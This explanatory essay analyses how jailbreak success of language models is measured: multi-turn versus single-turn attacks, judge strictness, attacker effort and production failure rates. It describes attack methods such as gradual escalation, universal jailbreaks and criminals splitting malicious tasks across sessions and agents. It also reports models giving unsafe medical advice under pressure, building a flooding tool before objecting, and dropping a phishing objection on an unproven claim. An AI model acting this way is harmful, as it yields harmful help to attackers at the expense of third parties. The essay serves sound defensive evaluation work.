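Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming succeeded much less often under the smaller budget. All three rely on abandoning a failing path and trying another, which means that much of their apparent strength came from search. Crescendo's success rate did not fall, because it rarely needed the extra exchanges.

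The judge mattered more than the budget. Across the five attacks and four target models, the smaller budget lowered the success rate by an average of 15 percentage points, and requiring three judges to agree lowered it by 32. On the same GPT-5 conversations, that requirement cut Foot-in-the-Door's rate from 71.1% to 12.0%. The attack's own judge seems to rate it unusually high, since its success rate was less than half as high when Zhang and colleagues scored it with another lenient judge.

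The three-judge figures may slightly understate how well an attack works if it stops as soon as its own judge reports a success, because further turns might have satisfied the stricter judges too. A fairer test would let the attack continue until all three judges agreed or the budget ran out.

With both controls in place, Crescendo rose from last to second among the attacks on GPT-5, and Foot-in-the-Door fell from second to last. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is −0.3, so choosing an attack by its published success rate would have been slightly worse than choosing at random. Crescendo ranked first on the other three target models.

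Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs a large collection of strategies. They ran two versions of an attack up to 15 times per goal, stopping once an attack succeeded. One version used a different prepared strategy each time. The other used the same strategy throughout and relied on randomness in the attacking model to vary the messages. The single-strategy version reached a high success rate within a few runs, while the version with many strategies improved more slowly and ended at about the same level.

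The conversations differed less than the strategies behind them. On Llama-3-70B, the version with many strategies had more varied opening messages, but averaged over all turns, the two versions' messages varied equally from run to run. Rerunning an attack can therefore achieve much of what an elaborate plan does. A new multi-turn attack may beat an older one because it could restart more times, so that is the first thing to check.

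The same data contain tentative evidence that a conversation adds more than extra attempts. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message based on the replies so far, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance and revise them only after a failure. With equal budgets and the stricter judging, Crescendo and X-Teaming were the two most successful attacks on all four models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these two may make better use of the model's replies. The five attacks differ in other ways too, but replacing Crescendo's message writer with one from another attack substantially lowered its success rate.

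### Ten turns against ten tries

MT-JailBench compares multi-turn attacks with one another. Comparing them with single messages requires a scoring rule that is fair to both, and *SEMA-AUTO* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a useful argument about what that rule should be.

Feng and colleagues write ASR≤T@N for the share of harmful goals for which at least one of N separate attempts succeeds within its first T replies. For a single-turn attack, T is 1, and this is the ordinary ASR@N. For one ten-turn conversation with any-turn scoring, it is ASR≤10@1. Comparing this with a single-turn ASR@1 gives the multi-turn attack ten chances and the single-turn attack one. They argue that it should instead be compared with the single-turn ASR@10, and that a multi-turn attack that scores lower than this is weaker than sending more single messages.

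Suppose a single message succeeds 5% of the time, and a ten-turn attack succeeds 35% of the time under any-turn scoring. The conversation looks seven times as dangerous. But ten independent tries at 5% succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

so an attacker who sent ten separate messages would have done better. The 35% shows no benefit from conversation at all.

If the attacker can retry and restart, N has to count every message the model answers, so an attacker allowed up to 150 messages should be compared with a single-turn ASR@150.

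The 40% is an upper limit, because repeated tries gain less when some goals are harder than others. This effect can be large. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent an older set of scripted conversations to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and by one judge's count 5.9% succeeded on the first try. Ten independent tries at that rate would give 46%, but the measured rate after ten tries was 13.4%.

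Those were repeated conversations, but repeated single messages can behave the same way. If the 5% message really had a 13% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, a ten-turn rate of 35% would be evidence that conversation helps a lot. Testers therefore have to measure the single-turn ASR@10 and can't calculate it from ASR@1. Repeated tries alone couldn't explain a multi-turn rate above the formula's ceiling, but a rate below it could occur whether or not the conversation helped.

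In *CompanionSafe*, 28.14% of seven-turn conversations with companion chatbots were unsafe. This is below the rate of up to 51% that seven independent tries could produce at the one-turn rate of 9.80%, so the rise with length doesn't by itself show that conversation weakened the models.

A ten-message gradual escalation should be compared with ten direct attempts, even though its opening messages don't ask for anything forbidden and so aren't really attempts. The attacker could have used those messages for direct attempts, so if escalation is worthwhile, it should succeed more often than ten direct attempts would.

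Feng and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem by scoring only the final reply, which gives every attack one chance. This is reasonable for ranking attackers, but it misses attacks that succeeded at an earlier turn and not at the last. They counted how many of the conversations that had succeeded at some turn ended in a reply that the judge called a failure. For their own earlier attack, SEMA, which fixes its messages in advance, the average share was between 10.9% and 30.8%, depending on the judge and the set of goals. For Foot-in-the-Door it was between 26.5% and 37.5%. For Crescendo, which stops when its own judge reports a success, it was between 6.0% and 10.7%.

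If an attack reached 80% of its goals at some turn and lost 30.8% of those successes by the end, its final-turn rate would be about 55%. The 80% figure is better for estimating how much harm a model can do. Comparing any-turn scores with a measured ASR@N avoids both problems.

### What remains when budgets match

Few studies allow that comparison directly. MT-JailBench has no single-turn attack, but we can estimate from its figures how strong one would have to be to match the multi-turn attacks. With ten exchanges and three judges, X-Teaming reached 25.2% of the goals on GPT-5. A single-message attack would need a success rate of 2.9% per try to match that in ten independent tries. Against GPT-4o, where Crescendo reached 67.3%, it would need 10.6%. Real tries tend to gain less than independent ones, so the required rates are probably higher, but they are still far below the multi-turn figures.

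*MultiBreak* is a set of 10,389 scripted conversations, each two to six turns long. For comparison, Song and colleagues had another program write single-message attacks for the same harmful goals, and gave each format one attempt. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In one of the categories where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations did 44.8 points better.

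The comparison favors the conversations. Song and colleagues generated conversations, tried them on four open models, and kept those that succeeded in at least 75% of the checks. They then trained the generator on the successes and repeated the process. The single messages came from a different generator and were not selected this way. If one single message in ten always worked and the rest never did, their success rate would be 10%, but the same kind of selection would raise it to 100%.

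The 44.8-point difference also overstates what a conversation adds, because Song and colleagues picked the five categories in which single messages had done worst. Some of those low scores will have come from bad luck or poorly chosen prompts, so almost any second attack would have looked better.

The judges' errors add more doubt. People checked a sample of the replies and found that one of the two main judges had flagged 60% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmless replies as harmful. The other agreed with the human labels on only 13% of that model's replies. Both judges were much more reliable on some of the other models.

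A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative. Song and colleagues took 50 harmful goals unlike those in their set and had the trained generators write new conversations for them. Averaged over three models, the original single messages succeeded 10.0% of the time, compared with 17.5% for conversations of two to six turns and 16.5% for conversations of seven to ten turns. The advantage here is at most 7.5 points, and the longer conversations did no better than the shorter ones.

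A second independent try with the single messages would have raised their success rate to as much as 19%, slightly more than either kind of conversation achieved. The single messages were also the original requests, without the disguises that a single-turn attacker would normally add. With only 50 goals, the estimates are rough, but they don't clearly show that conversation adds anything beyond what a second try could.

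Extra tries can't easily explain how often DeepSeek-r1 failed in *Breaking the Assumptions*, or all of the unsafe guidance in the medical conversations that Jamil and Schmitt tested. They account for part of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn results, and on some models only a small part.

In both results, the later messages in the conversations asked for different things than the single messages did, so neither result shows that conversation history was the cause. The merged-message experiment did keep the content fixed, and the history made little difference at the lower threshold. It's quite possible that conversations succeed mainly because they help attackers find requests the model will accept, and less because a long history weakens the model.

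An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same attacker ten messages per goal under three conditions. In the first, the attacker writes ten single messages without seeing any replies. In the second, the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message, but every message opens a new conversation. In the third, all ten messages belong to one conversation. If all three conditions used the same judge and any-turn scoring, the difference between the first two success rates would measure the value of reading replies, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of the conversation history.

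*Adaptive Adversaries* came close to the second condition because its defending models kept no memory between rounds. Its attackers succeeded 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. The highest success rate for a first message was 1%, and 15 independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once 14% of the time. So even in that experiment, the gain may come as much from the number of tries as from what the attackers learned from the replies.

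## How much effort a successful attack takes

The number of tries matters because real attackers have limited time, skill and money. Many will give up after a few refusals, so a successful attack may exist and still be rare. A clean single-turn test doesn't guarantee that multi-turn attacks will fail, but on this view it is still reassuring, because it suggests that the most obvious attacks fail and an attacker will have to work harder. The more extra effort an attack takes, the more reassuring the test result should be.

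Effort can mean attempts, turns, hours of expert work or money. An attack that takes many attempts can take little time, since a program can send thousands of messages in the time a person needs for one careful conversation. In any of these units, success can be written as a function Wₘ(B) of the budget B.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports robustness for a budget of n attempts, with attackers who adapt to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI calls this worst-case defender success, and it equals 1 − ASR@n. The result covers only the attempts that OpenAI's attackers made, so a better attacker might succeed more often with the same n. Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models, and the improvement is more convincing because OpenAI kept these attackers out of Astra's training.

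### The cheapest route

A clean single-turn test does put a lower limit on one kind of effort. Suppose an attacker keeps sending random single messages, each of which succeeds with probability p. After one try, the attacker has either succeeded or, with probability 1 − p, is back at the start. The average number of tries N therefore satisfies

N = 1 + (1 − p) × N

which gives N = 1/p. After 100 prompts without a failure, the upper limit on p is 2.95%, so this attacker needs at least about 34 tries on average. After 2,006 clean prompts, the figure is about 670.

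These are averages, so some attackers will need fewer tries. If p is 2.95%, about one attacker in 34 succeeds on the first try, and just over half succeed within 24 tries. At one message a minute, a person could send 34 messages in about half an hour and 670 in about 11 hours. A program could send either number far faster.

The larger problem is that attackers don't have to send random single messages. If several routes lead to the same harmful answer, with average costs C₁, C₂ and so on, the attacker's cost is

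C = min(C₁, C₂, …)

A lower limit of 34 messages on C₁ puts no lower limit on C, because C₂ might be two messages. With the toy chatbot that refuses only first messages, a million failed single messages would raise the lower limit on C₁ to more than 300,000 messages, but a successful attack would still take only two.

By the inclusion argument, adding conversations to a set of attacks can't raise the least effort needed for a successful attack. Some easy attacks don't involve a conversation. An attacker may copy a prompt someone else has found, or switch to a model with weaker protection. Anyone with an open-weight model can also alter it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals.

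### Expert hours

UK AISI also measures how long its experts take to break models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, and have found one in every system they tested.

The institute compared how long an expert needed to get two models, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, to answer requests about biological misuse. The first model took about 10 minutes and the second more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long.

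Part of that increase arose because the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness on the first model, while the second required a new attack. The 10 minutes therefore leave out the time someone else spent discovering that weakness. The increase is still real progress, since a developer who blocks the known attacks forces the next attacker to invent one. But the comparison covers only one pair of models and one team of attackers, and Xander Davies, who presented the institute's results in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), called attack time "a pretty rough metric".

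The times also vary greatly with the type of harm. Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A single effort figure for a model, or a single-turn ASR averaged over many kinds of request, can therefore be badly wrong for a particular kind. Recent models from different companies also differed, with some taking about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

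Seven hours is an upper limit on how long the fastest attack would take someone with the same skills and access, since a quicker one may exist. The institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack. Its experts also sometimes have help that outsiders lack. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of the usual guardrails, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. If the timed tests included similar access, an equally skilled outsider would probably have needed more time.

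The institute does not state whether the timed attacks were single-turn or multi-turn. Davies described universal jailbreaks as a way to carry out harmful processes that need many interactions with a model, but that description fits both kinds. An attacker could attach the same text to each request in a fresh conversation, or build up a conversation before making the requests. The timings therefore can't show how much effort an attacker saves by using multiple turns.

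In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much money an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for far less, and the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. The $14,000 estimate reflects the attacks FAR.AI tried, so a better attack might cost less. An attacker who would accept help from any of the four models has no reason to attack the expensive ones.

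### One jailbreak or one per turn

Some harmful projects need many answers, so they could take a lot of effort even when a single answer is easy to get. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI argues that serious help with cyberattacks takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs the task less well and the attacker's effort rises exponentially.

The average number of attempts an attacker needs rises exponentially with the number of turns if every refusal forces a restart, but only in proportion to the number of turns if the attacker can retry the refused turn. Suppose a task takes 24 turns and each attempt to get past a turn works half the time. The attacker needs 48 attempts on average if they can retry the same turn, and about 34 million if every refusal means starting the whole task again. Banning accounts pushes attackers towards restarting,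 while letting them reword a message or resume from an earlier turn pushes them towards retrying.

A universal jailbreak spares the attacker most of this effort, because the attacker finds it once and can use it at every turn. OpenAI accepts that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

### The simplest conversation that works

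The hours and dollars an attack takes depend on who is attacking. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, propose measuring the conversation instead. They note that a full risk estimate would require knowing who seeks harm, which conversations they would hold, what the model would answer and how harmful each answer would be. Nobody can realistically estimate all of that, so they measure how little a user has to type to get a harmful output.

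Their first measure, minimum conversational length, is the smallest total length of the user's messages in any conversation that reaches the output. The second, minimum conversational complexity, allows for the fact that a long message can be easy to write and a short one hard. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given text. No general method can calculate this exactly, so they estimate it with a language model. In the notation used earlier, a conversation's complexity is approximately

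the sum over turns of −log₂ P(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where P is the probability that a reference model gives to the user's message qₜ after the history Hₜ₋₁. A message with a probability of one in a million scores about 20 bits, and four such messages score about 80. The measure is the lowest such total among conversations that reach the harmful output.

A conversation can also help by supplying context for later questions. Once the publisher's chatbot has listed the suspects, a question about where each one was on the night of the death is easy to predict, so it adds little complexity. A reader limited to one message would have to supply the names and alibis themselves.

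Burden and colleagues illustrate the difference with three attacks that lead to the same harmful answer: a long fictional scenario, a short coded message and a simple two-turn conversation. The user's side of the conversation was about four times as long as the coded message, but it had the lowest complexity with all three language models used to measure it. With Meta's Llama 2, for example, it scored 115, against 134 for the coded message and 352 for the scenario.

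Any successful conversation gives an upper limit on the minimum, because a simpler one may exist. Burden and colleagues also note that the estimate depends on which conversations the researchers collect. The measure describes how hard a conversation is to write, which can differ from how hard it is to discover. A few ordinary questions may work only in an order that takes weeks to find, while someone can copy a very complex prompt with almost no effort.

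### Average attempts can mislead

Counting attempts until the first success is simpler, but the count is harder to interpret when some attacks never succeed. Miah and colleagues tested their defence, TRACE, against a program that searches for single-message jailbreaks, with up to ten attempts per goal. With TRACE, the average rose from 3.5 to 8.0 attempts on Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.4 to 9.2 on Qwen3-8B.

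These averages understate the change. With the defence in place, the program reached only 38.3% of the goals on Llama within ten attempts, and the published figures fit a calculation that counts each unreached goal as ten attempts. Such an average can't exceed ten, however strong the defence. For multi-turn attacks, Miah and colleagues use a better measure:

cost per success = average effort per goal / ASR

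By this measure, their single-turn figures for Llama give about 4 attempts per success without the defence (3.5/0.908) and about 21 with it (8.0/0.383). For Qwen, the number rises from about 4 to about 55.

Across the seven multi-turn methods, the defence multiplied the effort per successful attack on Llama by between 3.1 and 122. The highest figure comes from a method that succeeded on only two of 120 goals (1.7%), and a third success would have cut it to about 81. The methods measure effort in different units, including turns, separate attempts and rounds of search.

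An attacker who knew about the defence would avoid the method with the 122-fold increase and look for whichever method now took the least effort, which might be a single message. Within ten attempts, the single-message program reached 38.3% of the goals on the defended Llama, while the seven multi-turn methods reached between 1.7% and 21.7%. The attacks had different budgets, so these results don't fairly compare the formats, but they do show that the easiest route can change when a developer strengthens one part of a model's defences.

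### Automation and shared discoveries

Effort figures usually describe the first person to find an attack. If discovery costs D, n people use the result, and each use costs c, the average cost per person is

D/n + c

If 1,000 people use an attack that took seven hours to find, the discovery time works out to about 25 seconds per person. Similarly, the expert in the UK AISI comparison spent 10 minutes on the first model because someone else had already found the weakness.

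Single-message attacks are the easiest to copy, because the next user can paste the same text. An adaptive conversation is harder to reuse, because the model may reply differently and the new user has to respond. But programs can write those responses, and Ha and colleagues showed that one message can often replace a successful conversation. Sharing and automation can therefore remove much of the extra skill that a multi-turn attack requires.

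Automation also reduces the effort of finding jailbreaks. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 podcast episode, covers AI attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that also worked on leading systems. An attacker who searches on a small model at home sends no messages to the company whose product is the real target, so the company has no failed attempts to detect and no account to ban until the attack is ready.

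Developers can block attacks that become known. For example, OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. So a widely shared attack may stop working sooner than one its discoverer keeps private. However, the developer of an open-weight model can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

### When effort limits harm

Suppose every successful attack took at least seven hours and each attacker had to put in those hours separately. If 1,000 people wanted the forbidden help and 2% of them were willing to work that long, at most 20 could succeed. The effort required would limit harm even if the model could be broken. This example doesn't estimate how many users would attempt an attack.

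The bound fails if one of the 20 posts the attack online, because anyone who sees the post can then succeed within minutes. It also fails if only single-message attacks take seven hours and an attack spread over a conversation takes one. Even when the bound holds, it limits the number of successful attackers. That is more useful for harms that grow with that number, such as fraud, than for harms one person could cause alone. If people are seeking help with a biological weapon, 20 successes could be far too many.

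An effort figure can therefore support a bound on harm only for a stated model, set of safeguards, type of harm and group of attackers, and only if the testers searched seriously for easier attacks, including multi-turn ones. It no longer holds once the developer changes the model or its safeguards, someone publishes a quicker attack, or automated search becomes cheaper to run. Attackers' methods also improve. Davies reported that over two years of testing, the institute's own attackers developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress.

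The figure can also stop being relevant even if the model doesn't change. UK AISI points out that the cost of building a model with a given level of ability has fallen quickly, which makes it hard to ensure that every model with a dangerous ability is well defended. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay misuse and give society time to prepare. But once a poorly protected model can give the same help, attackers can use it instead, however many hours the better-protected model would take to break.

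## Failure rates among real users

Because most users never attack a chatbot, the deployed failure rate f may be tiny even if a determined attacker can always win. Let q be the share of conversations that are adversarial, a the share of those that succeed, and b the failure rate of all the other conversations. Then

f = q × a + (1 − q) × b

If attackers hold 1,000 of a million conversations (q = 0.1%) and succeed in 20% of them (a), they cause 200 failures. The other 999,000 conversations fail at a rate of 0.001% (b), which adds about 10 more. The overall failure rate (f) is therefore about 210 in a million, or 0.021%.

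Since a can't be more than 1, f is at most q + b. In the example, this limit is 0.101%, or about 1,010 failures per million conversations, even if every attack works. The limit covers multi-turn attacks, including methods nobody has invented yet. But it comes entirely from knowing the users, so a model that gave in to every jailbreak would have the same limit as one with a clean single-turn result, as long as q and b were the same.

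The example also assumes that ordinary users hardly ever run into failures. If their failure rate, b, were 0.1% instead of 0.001%, they would account for 999 failures, five times as many as the attackers. The two groups would account for equal numbers of failures if b were about 0.02%.

### When one failure could be catastrophic

A company can probably tolerate the 210 failures if they are insults, but the same rate is much more serious if a failure could help someone kill many people. Suppose each of the 200 successful attacks has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 18% over a million conversations and 86% over ten million, although f is 0.021% in both cases.

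A very small q doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one conversation in ten million is a serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon, every such attempt succeeds, and nothing else goes wrong. Then f is only 0.00001%, but a service with a billion conversations would have helped with 100 of these attempts.

What matters in such cases is the average harm per conversation:

q × a × Hₐ + (1 − q) × b × H_b

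Here Hₐ is the average harm from a successful attack, and H_b is the average harm from a failure with an ordinary user. For insults, the two are probably similar, so f is a reasonable summary. For weapons, Hₐ may be so large that the first term dominates however rare attackers are. In that case, a low f is weak evidence that total harm is low.

### Ordinary users hold conversations too

Public chat logs don't support the view that multi-turn failures concern only attackers and that a single-turn test covers everyone else. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares its collection of publicly shared conversations from April 2023 to October 2025 with two older collections.

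| Collection | Conversations | Mean turns | Median turns | Replies after the first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3,199,860 | 1.61 | 1 | 38% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2.02 | 1 | 50% |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | 4.62 | 2 | 78% |

The last column is calculated from the means. Each conversation has one first reply, so with an average of 1.61 turns, 0.61 of every 1.61 replies come later. At least half of the conversations in the two older collections ended after one turn, but between 38% and 50% of the replies still came after earlier turns, and a single-turn test never produces such replies.

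None of these collections is a fair sample of all chatbot use. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their chats. People chose which conversations to share in ShareChat, and they probably favoured long and interesting ones. Conversation length also varies by product. In ShareChat, conversations averaged 5.28 turns on ChatGPT and 1.41 on Perplexity, which people use more like a search engine.

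Customer service conversations can be longer than the typical public chat. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) analysed 4,000 real conversations with a customer-service agent, and only 24.3% had a single user message. The median was three user messages and the 95th percentile was ten.

Ordinary users also argue with models. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 98,007 English-language conversations from ShareChat and WildChat in which the user replied to the model at least once. A classifier labelled 368,644 of those replies as responses to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these, the user asked the model to support its answer or disputed it. Most of these users were presumably not trying to attack the model, but a user who disputes a refusal puts some of the same pressure on it as an attacker does.

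### How often models fail in production

A developer can estimate f directly, without the formula, by sampling real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they checked about 700,000 replies from a two-week period after release with a grading model. The next table compares some results with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test built from real conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong.

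| Category | Violations per 100,000 real replies | Failures on challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6.7% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21.0% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 2.9% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.0% |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.0% |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1.3% |

The harassment rate in real use was about 330 times lower than on the challenging prompts. This supports the argument that hard tests can make a model look much worse than most users will find it. The production rates for the nine categories of forbidden content that the study compared this way add up to 274 per 100,000 replies, so at most 0.27% of replies broke one of these rules.

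In the table, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but it broke the rule on that topic in roughly 80 of the 700,000 real replies, or 11.4 per 100,000. Every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a clean result on extremism, while the production rate varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000. The challenging prompts aren't a single-turn test, since they include earlier messages, but they show that a clean result can be weak evidence about rare failures. Ruling out a rate of 11.4 per 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 26,000 randomly drawn prompts without a failure.

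These rates are per reply, whereas f is per conversation. With five replies per conversation, a rate of 15.9 per 100,000 replies implies at most about 80 per 100,000 conversations, by the union bound.

Errors by the grading model matter a lot at such low rates. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add 10 per 100,000 to the measured rate, which is nearly the whole figure for non-violent wrongdoing.

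The sample also leaves out ways of using OpenAI's models that an attacker seeking privacy or automation has good reason to choose. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the developer interface. The rates therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use fairly well but may understate q × a for OpenAI's services as a whole.

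Williams and colleagues also tried to forecast these rates before release. They took real conversations with the previous model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it again. This method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 forbidden-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, while the challenging prompts did so for 7. It was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model.

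Unlike a single-turn test, this method gives the new model a realistic history, but it rewrites only one reply, so it can't capture how users react to the new model's answers. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't improve the forecasts much. That is mild evidence that these reactions matter little for average users, but it doesn't extend to attackers, whose methods depend on reacting to the model's answers.

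OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives forecasts of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol, including 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. GPT-5.4's figure was 63.4, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI changed its simulation method and merged the hate and harassment tests between the two. The forecast rate of forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% for GPT-5.5 to 0.07% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

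Production samples can't rule out rare catastrophic failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge in similar terms. Even if a developer found no failures in 700,000 replies, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 4.3 per million, or about 4,300 failures in a billion replies.

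### How many conversations are attacks

The production rates combine attackers and everyone else, so they don't measure q. Estimating q requires separating attacks from other conversations, which the available methods do crudely.

One candidate estimate of q comes from safety filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage filter that Anthropic ran silently alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some flagged queries were harmless, and the filter will have missed some attacks, so q could be higher or lower than 0.05%.

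Another candidate is offensive or objectionable language. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) counts a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model were toxic, and as a failed one if only the user was.

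This is a poor way to find attacks. Many people swear at a chatbot without wanting anything forbidden, and the reader who politely asks about each suspect's alibi would count as a normal user. Intentions are also hard to guess from the setting. The researchers read a sample of conversations from two hacker events and a site for sharing unusual chats, and found that most weren't jailbreak attempts.

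Taken at face value, these figures put q between 0.05% and about 6%, so the bound q + b would allow between 500 and about 60,000 successful attacks per million conversations. The bound is valid, but nobody can use it with much confidence without better estimates of q.

### Patients who push back

Some failures happen to people who mean no harm, and medical advice is an obvious place to look for them. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, May 2026) extended 466 risky patient questions into four-turn conversations. In one version, the follow-up messages were fixed in advance and added urgency, then a false claim of authority, then emotional pressure. In another, a second model read the replies and chose its own tactics. A judge model scored each reply, and the next table gives the share it rated unsafe.

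| Model and follow-ups | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, fixed | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, adaptive | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, adaptive | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

After one turn, the two models' rates of unsafe replies did not differ significantly. After four turns with the same simulated user, one model gave unsafe replies 19 times as often as the other. Claude seems to have treated persistence as a warning sign, since it explicitly pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth replies. However, at least 31.8% of Claude's conversations failed when an unsafe reply at any turn counted as a failure.

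Neither model had a clean result overall, but GPT-4.1-mini came fairly close in one category. When patients asked about harmful treatments, 6.1% of its first replies were unsafe. By the fourth turn of the adaptive version, the figure was 61.6%.

Claude's good result may also depend on which model wrote the follow-ups. When another copy of Claude wrote them, 49.4% of the tested Claude's second replies were unsafe, compared with 28.3% when the weaker GPT-4o-mini did. The later turns of the experiment with two copies of Claude are unusable because the attacking copy increasingly refused to write follow-ups, and its refusals went to the tested copy as if a patient had written them.

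These numbers are not estimates of b, because the questions are risky by design and the attacker in the adaptive version, unlike an ordinary patient, is instructed to obtain harmful advice. The fixed messages are closer to what a frightened person might write. Neither model had a system prompt, and GPT-4o-mini served as both attacker and judge in the main comparison, which could have affected the scores. Still, rates this high can matter even if such conversations are rare. If one ordinary conversation in 1,000 went like the fixed version, a 58.6% failure rate would add about 0.06 percentage points to b, nearly 60 times the value of b in the example.

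In a post of 26 August 2025, which Allmind quotes, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". According to Neuronfeed, the company later reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, one can't tell how many unsafe replies remain. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra in mental-health conversations with simulated users who react to the model. It checked every reply and found an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that these deliberately difficult tests don't represent average use.

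### Logs of real attackers

Evidence about *a*, the success rate of real attacks, is the hardest to get because attackers rarely publish their conversations, though some leave them behind by mistake. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs from criminals' computers that ran AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes the attackers as having all levels of skill and mostly using closed models.

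Talos found that attackers used unsophisticated methods. Many claimed to own the systems they were targeting or described the work as a security exercise. Others split a risky project across several sessions and files so that each piece looked harmless. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an extreme case, a toolkit with more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective.

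A single-turn test could include a false claim of ownership, and many probably do, but it can't include a project spread over several sessions. Even f may miss that kind of misuse, because every conversation can look innocent when the harm is assembled from harmless replies.

Some models in the logs also objected too late or withdrew their objections. One unskilled operator asked for a tool that floods websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model delivered the basic tool before it started to object, and then kept objecting. In another case, a model called a mass-mailing scheme "phishing-adjacent" but withdrew the objection when the operator claimed, without proof, that the recipients were existing customers.

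These logs show that real attackers use conversations and often succeed with simple methods. They can't be used to estimate *a*, because Talos had logs only from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and an attacker who gave up after three refusals would have left little worth analysing. Cisco's commercial interest is also a concern, but the quoted exchanges are still good evidence that these failures happened.

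Anthropic's own cases have a similar limitation. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The longer version of the report says Anthropic chose these from a larger number of banned accounts because it had enough detail to classify their techniques. The 832 accounts are therefore not a random sample of attackers, and they exclude anyone Anthropic didn't catch.

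### Watching accounts instead of messages

A developer can lower f by keeping track of who is asking, without changing how the model answers any particular message. Banning an attacker's account prevents further conversations, which lowers q. Treating suspicious users more strictly lowers a. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, which is the natural defence against the split projects in the Talos logs.

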